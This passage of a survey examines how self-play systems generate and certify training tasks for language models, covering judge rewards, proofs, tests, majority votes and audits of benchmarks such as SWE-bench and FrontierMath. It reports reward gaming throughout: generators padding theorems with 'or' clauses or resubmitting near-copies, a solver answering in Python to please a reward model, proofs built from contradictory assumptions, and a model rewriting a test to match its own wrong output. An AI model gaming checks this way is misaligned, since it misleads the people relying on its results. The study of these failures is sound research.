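$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big).$$

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much the theorem would help with its target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and measures how complex the theorem's conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises it doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero. The table shows scores for some cases, assuming no redundant premises and a solve rate outside the top 30%.

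| Generated theorem | Proved | Relevance | Complexity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful, simple conclusion | 4 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated, simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Very useful, tangled conclusion | 1 of 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Very useful, simple conclusion | 0 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalizes clutter much more than irrelevance. A hard theorem unrelated to its target scores almost as high as a very useful one of medium difficulty. Much of the relevance must therefore come from the generator's prompt, which contains the target and an instruction to produce a lemma that would help prove it.

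### What the generator wrote without a judge

Bailey and colleagues removed only the judge's factor from the reward. The generator then produced far more theorems that the solver could prove and learn from, yet the solver proved fewer targets. More than 80% of the generated theorems ended up with conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. Given one target about the sides of a triangle, the full system produced a theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural case to prove first. Without the judge, the system produced a convoluted string of alternatives.

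Bailey and colleagues describe this as gaming the solve-rate reward, but they don't say why "or" is such a good way to do it. One likely reason is that "or" insures the generator against writing something false. Suppose that each clause it writes has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others. A theorem with one clause is then true 30% of the time, while a theorem that joins four with "or" is true whenever any of them is, which happens with probability

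$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

The solver still has to work out which clause to prove, so the theorem isn't necessarily easy. If this is right, giving no reward for impossible tasks helped cause the degenerate ones, because it created an incentive to guard against impossibility.

The drop in "or" conclusions when the judge is present is weaker evidence than it looks. It happens partly because the judge is instructed to give a high complexity mark to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, and a high mark means no reward. The number of targets proved is a better test because counting them doesn't involve the judge's instructions or marks.

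### How much the useless theorems cost

To compare the versions, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far. After $C$ attempts at proofs, the share is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting share, $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set where and how sharply the curve rises, and $A$ is the share it approaches with unlimited attempts. The fitted value of $A$ was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it, a gap of 1.6 points or about 53 theorems.

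That gap is small given how dramatically the generator's output changed, and it is close to the uncertainty of the fits. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run on random halves of its data, $A$ had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both fits are equally uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6, the same as the gap. Leaving out the last 30% of the main run also moved $A$ by 1.6%. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeats.

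The version with the judge was ahead at every point in training, which makes a real benefit more likely than the fits alone would. But without the judge, the surge of solvable theorems began only at around 4 million attempts, so some of the earlier lead probably had another cause, such as the judge's preference for relevant theorems. Because the surge started late, the harm could also grow in longer runs, as Bailey and colleagues expect.

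Three more comparisons help gauge how much the judge matters. In one, the solver was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, using the best of three training rules.

| Version | Targets proved |
|---|---|
| Full method | Most (fitted limit 67.1%) |
| No judge | Slightly fewer (65.5%) |
| Generator never trained, no judge | Fewer again, but above ordinary reinforcement learning |
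| No targets in the prompt, no judge | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

The full method's fitted limit was 7% above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. If that means percentage points, self-play without a judge achieved about three quarters of the gain. Showing the generator an unsolved target mattered much more than adding the judge. Without a target, the generator wrote many theorems that had proofs and were difficult for the solver, but they didn't help it solve the targets. This is the best evidence in the paper that solvability and difficulty aren't enough to make a task useful.

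The frozen generator couldn't learn to game anything, but the solver soon mastered the kind of theorem it wrote and ran out of useful practice. Training the generator worked better, even though it drifted into degenerate tasks made of strings of "or".

The useless theorems did little damage partly because the solver also kept practising on the targets. If every generated theorem were worthless, training would be ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, with some computation wasted. The programming solvers that collapsed without a gate had no outside tasks to practise on.

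With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter solver proved more targets after 6.3 million attempts than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved with four attempts per target. It also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it had 8 million attempts and ordinary reinforcement learning had 4 million.

Success also depended on how the solver was trained. With CISPO, a rule that scores each attempt against others at the same theorem, much as GRPO does, the solver's answers soon lost their variety, and it tended to prove a theorem in all eight attempts or in none. Neither outcome earns the generator a reward, and a judge can't help when there are no theorems of intermediate difficulty to score. The generator therefore stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

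### Could the generator learn to please the judge?

Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, read the resulting theorems and revised the judge's instructions to penalise the faults they found. The final judge is good at catching faults that people had already found in this generator's work. It might do less well with a new generator or subject, where the useless tasks would look different. The untrained judge also followed the required format only 55% of the time, so the researchers trained it on 2,048 sample judgements from GPT-4.1 mini, a larger commercial model, which means that self-guidance relied partly on an outside model.

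Training a generator against a frozen judge rewards any output the judge wrongly approves. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. This is only an analogy for task generation, because the model judged answers rather than tasks.

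In the Lean experiment, the judge's scores started high and stayed high. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the scores would also stay high if the generator had learned to fool the judge. A better sign is that the solver kept proving new targets, which the generator couldn't fake by fooling the judge. Even if the generator does get a useless theorem past the judge and into training, the proof checker still rejects false proofs.

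Bailey and colleagues think a frozen judge probably won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most helpful practice will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the judge on which generated theorems came shortly before a breakthrough on the target. Their data show some sign of such a pattern. Among the last 300 targets to be proved, the generated theorems were more often suitable for training as the solver got closer to a proof. But a solver that was improving at a topic for any reason would produce the same pattern, so a judge trained on it might learn to reward theorems that only coincided with the improvement.

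Pu and colleagues regard this kind of judge as a soft signal that designers could combine with an execution gate. A judge can also act as the gate itself. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) use one this way for long answers, plans and other open-ended work where no program can certify a solution. Their frozen judge rejects tasks that have little to do with their source document. They report that without this check, the generator drifted to generic tasks unrelated to the document. This suggests that irrelevance isn't peculiar to mathematics, though the tasks had no certificates with or without the check.

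### The "adversarial nonsense" in Language Self-Play

An earlier case appears to strongly support adding a quality reward. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model write instructions and follow them, while a separate reward model scored the responses. The generator had a minimax reward. They say that in some experiments the game eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense", and that a quality reward let training continue more or less indefinitely.

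The one example Kuba and colleagues describe is a failure of the solver rather than the generator's instructions. With a particular reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped, because the reward model scored such answers highly. Kuba and colleagues used a different reward model for their published results, so those results don't measure how bad the Python problem was.

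The quality reward also covers the response, not only the task. A frozen copy of the original model awards up to seven points, two for the clarity of the request and five for the response, and both players receive this reward. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original Llama-3.2-3B in a standard test of following instructions.

| Self-play starts from | Without quality reward | With quality reward |
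|---|---|---|
| The original model | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| A model already trained on human-written requests (40.9%) | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The quality reward made almost no difference when self-play started from the original model, but it added 3.1 points when self-play started from the trained model. In the latter case, self-play without the reward did slightly worse than no self-play. This is some evidence that a quality reward helps, but it is little evidence about solvable tasks in particular, because nothing checked whether the requests were possible. One request was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, and another was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

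### Working backwards from hard problems

Besides using a judge, one way to keep tasks relevant is to start from problems that people already want solved. Bailey and colleagues do this with their target theorems, and *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) does it for programming without a judge. Its target problems, called goalposts, are the 146 of 601 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model never solved in 100 attempts, either at any saved stage of three training runs or after self-play with *Absolute Zero*. A further training run on the hard problems didn't solve them either.

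The generator sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, the lemma. If the solver passes the lemma between 30% and 70% of the time, the generator then writes a harder variant of it, the lift, without seeing the goalpost again. The two rewards, for a pass rate $p$ inside the permitted range, are

$$r_{\text{lemma}} = [4p(1-p)]^5, \qquad r_{\text{lift}} = 10\,p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9.$$

The lemma reward peaks at $p = 0.5$ and the lift reward at $p = 0.1$. In one case, the goalpost is about a man in iron armour on a grid, who can't move once he is next to a magnet. The lemma asks for the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift allows diagonal connections. Every generated task must also pass validity checks like those in *Absolute Zero* and differ enough from earlier tasks.

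On 216 newer problems, the percentages solved in one attempt and in at least one of 20 attempts were:

| Training | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Real problems only | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| GASP and real problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

GASP's advantage over *Absolute Zero* at 20 attempts is about 2.5 points, or five or six of the 216 problems. For each GASP run, Jana and colleagues chose the saved model that did best on these same problems, which inflates GASP's score. The *Absolute Zero* figure comes from a model that its developers released from a single run and chose for its overall performance on several tests. GASP also adds a new variety filter and uses different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goalposts, although GASP got its result with far fewer training steps.

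GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some stage of its three runs. The other methods solved none, but Jana and colleagues had picked the goalposts because those methods failed on them. A version of GASP that skipped the lemmas and went straight to hard variants is a fairer comparison, and it solved only two. The successes were also fragile, since a goalpost solved within 100 attempts at one stage often went unsolved at the next.

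GASP also doesn't check that a lemma leads towards its goalpost. Jana and colleagues found that the generator often borrowed a problem's story but missed its underlying idea, or made a task harder by adding constraints. They suggest adding a judge, which would again raise the question of whether the generator could game it.

### Measuring where a task moves the solver

*CompassPlay* replaces opinions about usefulness with an estimate of it. The designers choose some reference problems that represent what they want the solver to learn, with correct solutions. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's loss on those solutions, which falls as the solver becomes more likely to produce them, and let $g$ be the gradient of its loss on a correct solution to a generated task. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that task lowers the reference loss by about

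$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the solver's parameters and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of the reference loss. The product on the right also grows when $g$ is merely large, so the reward uses only the angle between the two gradients:

$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

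A task gets this reward only if the solver passes it sometimes but not always. Two tasks with the same solve rate can get very different rewards, which can't happen when the reward depends only on difficulty.

The first experiment used *Absolute Zero*'s programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Over three runs, compared with the $1-s$ reward, the new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding tests and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics tests. The coding gain is more than three times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be luck. That is a little odd, because the reference problems were all mathematics. Computing the gradients also increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both rewards were given 69 GPU-hours, the new reward scored about a point higher in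 coding and less than a point higher in mathematics.

The second experiment used the same 3,323 Lean targets as Bailey and colleagues, but here the generator started from theorems that the solver had already proved. The reference for each new theorem was the proof of its starting theorem. The generator soon learned to resubmit the starting theorem, which was the surest way to match that proof's gradient. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, and in an earlier check 77.5% were identical apart from the names. A renamed copy of a proved theorem is about as solvable as a task can be, yet these copies earned a high reward from a measure designed to detect usefulness.

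The designers fixed this by multiplying the reward by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the share of distinct words and symbols that the two theorems have in common. Copying fell below 0.5%. The system then matched the difficulty reward's final total in 93 rounds instead of 150, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. The totals after 150 rounds were closer, at 2,031 targets against 2,010. New proofs come slowly by that stage, so a lead of a few theorems can mean a large saving in time. Each figure comes from a single run.

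Compared with the difficulty reward, rewarding novelty without gradient alignment did worse by an average of 7.9 targets, while rewarding both did better by 13.6. The version that mostly copied did better by 3.1, which is too small a difference to mean much. As in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a generator could produce mostly degenerate tasks without making the solver do worse than it did with the simpler alternative.

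## Does a passing certificate show that a task is well posed?

The near-copies that *CompassPlay*'s generator produced were useless but fair, since a correct proof passed and an incorrect one failed. A certificate doesn't guarantee even that fairness for every task. A passing reference solution shows that the solution and the checker are consistent with each other, but both can contradict the instruction.

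Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, give definitions that make this gap precise. For a given task, let $Y$ be the set of attempts that really are correct and $Z$ the set that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct:

$$Z \subseteq Y \ \text{(sound)}, \qquad Y \subseteq Z \ \text{(complete)}.$$

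A certificate shows only that $Z$ isn't empty. It says nothing about $Y$, and neither inclusion follows from it.

### One small task and four failures

Suppose a generator writes the instruction "Write a Python function that returns the two highest different temperatures in a list of sensor readings." It adds a reference solution and some tests, and the solution passes them. The task can still be bad in at least four ways.

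The generator may have overlooked the word "different", both in the solution and in the tests. Its solution sorts the list and takes the last two values. For readings of 18, 21 and 21, it returns 21 and 21, as its test expects, but the right answer is 18 and 21. A solver that follows the instruction scores 0, and one that makes the generator's mistake scores 1. Failure cases like those in Code-as-Task probably wouldn't help, because a generator that misread the instruction this way might list 18 and 21 as an answer to reject. Solutions that others write from the instruction alone would expose the problem.

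The checker can also reject correct solutions. If the test expects the list [21, 18], a function that returns [18, 21] fails, though the instruction doesn't specify an order. Independently written solutions reveal this problem too, if they vary about as much as the solver's attempts will. When one of them fails, somebody still has to decide whether the solution or the test is at fault. Some checkers reject correct work only occasionally. If the test gives the function a millisecond to finish, the outcome may depend on how busy the machine is, and detecting this requires running the reference solution repeatedly.

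The checker can also accept wrong solutions. If the only test uses the readings 15, 18 and 21 in that order, a function that returns the last two items of any list will pass without comparing temperatures. Failure cases are the natural remedy, but they cover only the wrong programs that somebody thought of.

Finally, the reference solution may use information that the solver isn't given. Suppose the sensor records 999 whenever it malfunctions. The generator created the data with this rule, so its solution leaves out the 999s, but the rule isn't in the instruction. The solution and tests handle the data correctly, but a solver working from the instruction will report a temperature of 999 degrees. To catch this, the designers need a solution that works from only the instruction and files the solver gets. Rerunning the reference solution under those conditions is enough if it reads a file that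 the solver lacks. But if the generator typed the number 999 into the code, the rerun would still pass, so a fresh agent has to write a new solution.

Two of these remedies depend on independent solutions, and copies of one model may not be very independent. Suppose a model misreads 10% of instructions, and when it misreads an instruction, it always does so in the same way. If the misreadings occur at random in each attempt, a reference solution and three further solutions will all share a misreading on only 1 task in 10,000. If the model misreads the same tenth of the instructions in every attempt, all four solutions will share a misreading on 1 task in 10, and comparing them will reveal none of these errors. Real models presumably fall between these extremes.

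### Proofs, outputs, tests and votes

Certificates differ a lot in how much they rule out. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

| Certificate | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification on every permitted input | The specification |
| Executed output | The program returned this value on this input | The value may change between runs, or the program may not match a question asked in words |
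| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on a few inputs | Its behaviour on other inputs, or the expected results |
| Majority vote | Most attempts gave this answer | The answer |

Formal proof comes first because it covers inputs nobody has tried. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. Their generator writes a specification, which lists the conditions the input will meet and those the output must meet. The solver writes a program and any hints Verus needs to construct a proof. Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the output conditions hold for every permitted input.

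This worked well as a training signal. A 3-billion-parameter model that trained on a set of problems and on new ones it generated solved 25.3% of a separate set of basic programming problems in one attempt, compared with 11.0% when it trained without the new ones. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all the solver's programs, whether or not Verus had accepted them, the model solved only 11.3%. Like the result with the unchecked Codex pairs, this shows that keeping wrong solutions out of training helps, but it isn't evidence about whether the specifications were good.

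An example from Wilf and colleagues shows how a specification can go wrong. The task is to return the largest element of a non-empty list, and the specification requires the output to be at least as large as every element and to be in the list. If a generator left out the second condition, a program that ignores the list and always returns the largest integer Rust can store would meet the specification, and Verus would prove it correct. As they note, the proof is sound only relative to the specification.

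Formal checkers such as Verus also reject some correct programs, because no general-purpose verifier for a full programming language can be both sound and complete. Wilf and colleagues chose a training method that imitates accepted solutions and ignores the rest, partly because a method like GRPO could push the solver away from a correct program that Verus had rejected.

An executed output covers only one input, but *Absolute Zero*'s output-prediction tasks involve only that input. The program is also the instruction itself, so the generator can't misread it. Little can go wrong apart from programs with random output, and a second run catches many of those. The certificate is much weaker when the question is in words and the generator writes code to answer it, because running the code shows what it computes, not whether it fits the question. The ranking therefore has limits, since a Python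 puzzle with an executed answer may well be better posed than an English problem with a proof of its formal translation.

Unit tests check a handful of inputs. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a task to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, with a single test on the number 3. A program that returns True only for 3 would pass.

Tests that a generator writes can also have wrong expected results, and the reward may encourage such errors. In the coding version of *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the generator writes a problem with five tests and no reference solution. The solver earns the fraction of tests that it passes, and the generator earns 1 if that fraction is strictly between 0 and 1. If the solver writes a correct program and all five tests are right, the generator earns nothing. If one of the tests is wrong, the same program passes only four and the generator earns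 the full reward. Requiring a reference solution that passes all five tests would expose the wrong test unless the solution contained the same mistake. Despite this incentive, self-play raised the model's score on 123 competition problems from 32.0% to 39.1%.

### When the answer is a vote

Majority voting uses no outside check. *Self-Questioning Language Models* uses it for arithmetic and algebra because checking such an answer takes about as much work as finding it. The solver answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the key, and attempts that match it receive a reward of 1.

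Whether this produces good keys depends on how often the solver is right to begin with. Suppose that there is one tempting wrong answer, and that each of $n$ attempts independently gives the right one with probability $p$. For odd $n$, the vote is correct with probability

$$\sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

With nine attempts, that is 98% at $p = 0.8$, 73% at $p = 0.6$ and 27% at $p = 0.4$. Voting makes a good solver's key better and a poor solver's key worse. (If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

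This fits the results on three-digit multiplication. The model initially solved 79% of the test problems, a level at which a vote is usually reliable, and self-play raised that to 95%. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44% to 60%, but a control run that rewarded the format of the answer reached 55%, so much of that gain may not have come from the votes.

As the questions in *R-Zero* got harder, the share of its voted answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*. Correctness was judged against a stronger language model, which also makes mistakes. If that model's answers were right, more than a third of the answer keys in the third round were wrong. The reward probably contributes to the decline, since *R-Zero* rewards its generator most for questions on which about half the attempts agree, and a vote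 on such questions is easily wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring correct answers remains a significant challenge in subjects with no outside way to check them.

And as with Pu and colleagues' agreement reward, a vote can settle on an answer to a question that has none.

### Proving anything from a contradiction

A task can have even the strongest kind of certificate and still be worthless, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions has a valid proof whatever its conclusion.

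*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), a project that trained a model on machine-written theorems in Lean, gives an example from its own data. One generated statement assumed that every complex number $z$ satisfies

$$z^2 = -1, \qquad z^3 = -1, \qquad z^6 = 1.$$

Setting $z = 1$ in the first equation gives $1 = -1$, from which a prover can derive any conclusion. Lean correctly accepts such a proof, but the proof establishes nothing about the theorem's supposed subject.

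Models do find these shortcuts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The original problem concerns an infinite repeating string of letters and specifies the length of its shortest repeating block. The Lean version misstated this condition, implying that moving the string by zero places changes it. A model derived a contradiction from this false claim and used it to prove the Lean theorem without doing any combinatorics. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

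In self-play, both models could earn reward from such a theorem. Lean would accept the solver's proof, and if the solver found the contradiction in only one or two of its eight attempts, the theorem would score well on a learnability reward because it would appear suitably hard. The solver would get better at finding contradictions, which is a real skill but not the one the training is meant to teach.

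*DeepSeek-Prover* tests for contradictory assumptions by keeping a statement's assumptions, replacing its conclusion with "False", and asking the model to prove the result. If the model succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory and the statement is discarded. Failure is less informative, because a contradiction may be too hard for the model to find. A solver can't exploit a contradiction it can't find, but a stronger solver later in training might find it. Self-play would therefore probably need to repeat the test.

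*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) starts from an existing proof instead. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. The check needs no search for a new proof, but it can miss contradictory assumptions that the existing proof didn't use. It was motivated by a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a pair of functions from optics. The statement had looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other.

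Program specifications have the same weakness. If a specification requires the input list to be both empty and non-empty, no input is permitted, so every program meets it. Wilf and colleagues filter new specifications by compiling each one around a placeholder program that Verus trusts without proof. This filter seems able to establish only that a specification is properly written, because the placeholder would also get through with contradictory requirements, though they describe the filter as checking logical consistency as well as syntax.

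A formal statement can also be consistent but not mean what its author intended. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, presents 68 mathematical problems in Lean. An AI system translated 18 of them. Epoch AI says that people can trust a solution that Lean accepts as long as the statement is correct, but warns that its own statements may contain errors.

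### How often a solution and its check share an error

The shared misreading of "different temperatures" was a made-up example, but Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) counted similar real cases in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how structures bend, stretch and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. The models could run code, write their own tests and revise their work before submitting it. The researchers then checked each submission against independent reference results.

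Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 submissions that failed this evaluation. In 71 (28.5%), the model's program and the reference calculation the model wrote to test it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a parameter that describes how a metal hardens, and used the same misinterpretation to calculate its expected test results. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

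The 28.5% is a share of failures, not of all passing certificates. Of the models' 1,020 attempts, 926 ended in a submission, and these errors affected about 8% of those submissions. The count is approximate because language models assigned the labels. Three judged each of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the 145 in which their labels differed in any way.

The most common problem, found in 73.1% of the failures, was that the tests left out relevant conditions, such as distorted shapes or other kinds of loading. In another 12.0%, the model changed a test or explained away its result instead of fixing the program. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong output. Any generator that is allowed to revise both its solution and its checker until they agree can do the same, so a certificate that passes after several revisions is weaker evidence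 than one that passes the first time.

The study also suggests that a model that solves tasks well doesn't necessarily write good checkers. In a separate experiment, models wrote tests that had to accept a correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests did both. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests.

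Splitting the work between two models helped. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. In one case, the first version of a program matched an exact solution to within about $10^{-11}$, but when the tester tried other shapes and loads, seven of its 15 tests failed. The causes included a wrong derivative, and the program passed the independent evaluation after two corrections.

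In this set-up, the tester had to approve every submission and all its tests had to pass, but 16 of 170 submissions (about 9%) were still wrong. The certificates came from a separate and very capable model, and the tasks had detailed instructions written by people. The study doesn't compare two models with one model given the same computing budget, so some of the improvement may have come from extra computing rather than the second model's independence.

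### Flaws in tasks that people had checked

The largest audits of certified tasks cover evaluation sets that people built. The error rates they found don't carry over directly to generated training tasks, but many of the audited tasks came with a certificate that a gate would have accepted.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. Each has a description of a bug or a missing feature, a patch that a programmer wrote to fix it, and tests that fail before the patch and pass after it. The patch is therefore a reference solution. Three software engineers also reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

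OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention.

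One problem asks the solver to make a diagram tool recognize Python's type annotations. The original programmer named a function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The description never gives the name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. In another problem, the original patch fixed three faults in a function in the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Both original patches pass because the programmers who wrote them had information that the solver lacks.

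The 138 problems were those that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, so they should contain more unfair problems than the rest. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the full set would be about 16%. Selecting problems that a model fails also tends to miss lenient checkers, because they make problems easier to pass.

The audit also complicates the use of fresh solvers as a test, because solving a task isn't evidence that its description is clear if the solver has already seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes.

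OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five assigned to each, and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both figures leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

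This audit could find lenient checkers. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks lowers the two estimates to about 25% and 23%. Both are close to the top of the 15 to 24% range for unsolvable tasks given in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes a separate audit of the whole set.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, that come with answers instead of patches. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The review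 covered the whole set, so the percentage isn't inflated by selecting difficult cases, but the list of changes doesn't separate wrong answers from unclear questions.

Generated tasks could be better or worse than these. OpenAI notes that the tests in software projects were written to confirm one particular change rather than to define what any good solution must do. A generator that writes a task from scratch can avoid that mismatch. It can also show the solver its tests, as in Wei and colleagues' software self-play, so that a required function name is at least visible. But a solver that can read the tests can also write code that does nothing except pass them, which makes lenient checkers more dangerous.

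## Does the requirement limit difficulty to what can already be solved?

In its strong form, the objection is that requiring certificates would hold training at the level models have already reached. If someone must solve a task before a solver may train on it, no training task can be harder than the best available solver can manage. This hardly matters for a small model, since a larger one can check its tasks. But the developers of the strongest model have no better solver, and the tasks they most want are the ones no model can do yet.

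A generator can certify that a task is solvable by starting from a solution and building the task around it. Nobody then has to solve the finished task, which may be far harder to solve than it was to build. The objection applies only to certificates found by search, where an agent receives the finished task and tries to solve it.

### Terminal tasks that o3 could solve

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, certify tasks by search. Their tasks are for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal, for example to analyse a log file or configure a shell. A language model generates each task in stages:

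1. It writes an instruction, with hidden notes that give the exact file contents and the expected result.
2. It writes a definition of the starting environment and some tests for it. If the tests fail, it sees the errors and tries again, for up to three rounds.
3. It writes the checker, which is a second set of tests, and the pipeline confirms that these don't already pass at the start.
4. OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times, and the task stays if at least one attempt passes.

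The last stage discarded about half of the candidates. Of the 3,255 tasks that remained, o3 had solved roughly half in all 16 attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained three small models on the tasks using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates before and after training.

| Model | Held-out generated tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
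|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on a stronger model's terminal sessions | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks written by people, so the last row is a rise from about one task to about six.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter introduces a "capability ceiling", because the pipeline can only produce tasks that o3 can solve. The ceiling probably didn't hold these models back, since even the best of them still failed 41% of the held-out generated tasks. Of the Terminal-Bench tasks that model never solved, it got stuck repeating commands in 39% and ran out of turns in 26%, with some overlap. A model close to o3's level would be more likely to run short of hard tasks.

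### Sixteen failures

The filter also discards tasks that o3 can do. If a valid task has a probability $p$ of success on each independent attempt, it survives 16 attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Survives 16 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 15% | about 300 |
| 5% | 56% | 59 |
| 20% | 97% | 14 |

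The less often o3 solves a task, therefore, the less likely the task is to pass the filter. Nearly all tasks that o3 solves one time in five get through, while most that it solves one time in a hundred don't. If a batch contains equal numbers of each, the harder tasks make up only about 13% of those that pass.

Sixteen failures also don't show whether a task is impossible or just hard. A task with a true success rate of 17% would produce sixteen straight failures about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level the rate could be anything from zero to about 17%. Suppose 100 candidates include 40 impossible tasks, 20 that o3 solves 5% of the time, and 40 easy ones. The filter discards about 49, nine of them valid. If the batch instead has 30 impossible tasks, 22 that o3 solves 1% of the time, and 48 easy ones, the filter still discards about 49, but 19 of them are valid. Both batches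 match the reported loss of about half.

A model may be able to solve a problem it has repeatedly failed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares language models with versions of themselves trained by reinforcement learning, using eight attempts at each problem. The trained versions solved 448 problems that the originals failed in all eight attempts. With further attempts, the originals solved 244 of those, or 54%.

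Keeping every unsolved task isn't a good answer either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer selected training tasks, lists several flaws that can make a task look too hard, including missing context, formatting errors and impossible questions. It also warns that impossible questions can lead a model to cheat.

The strong objection is weaker when the validator improves. In the theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues, the solver certifies theorems by proving them, so the limit on difficulty rises as the solver learns. It may come to routinely solve tasks it once passed one time in a hundred, and occasionally solve tasks it could not solve before. To use these gains, the system has to retry rejected tasks or generate similar ones later. The limit stops rising if the validator stops improving, and the same is true of the antagonist in PAIRED.

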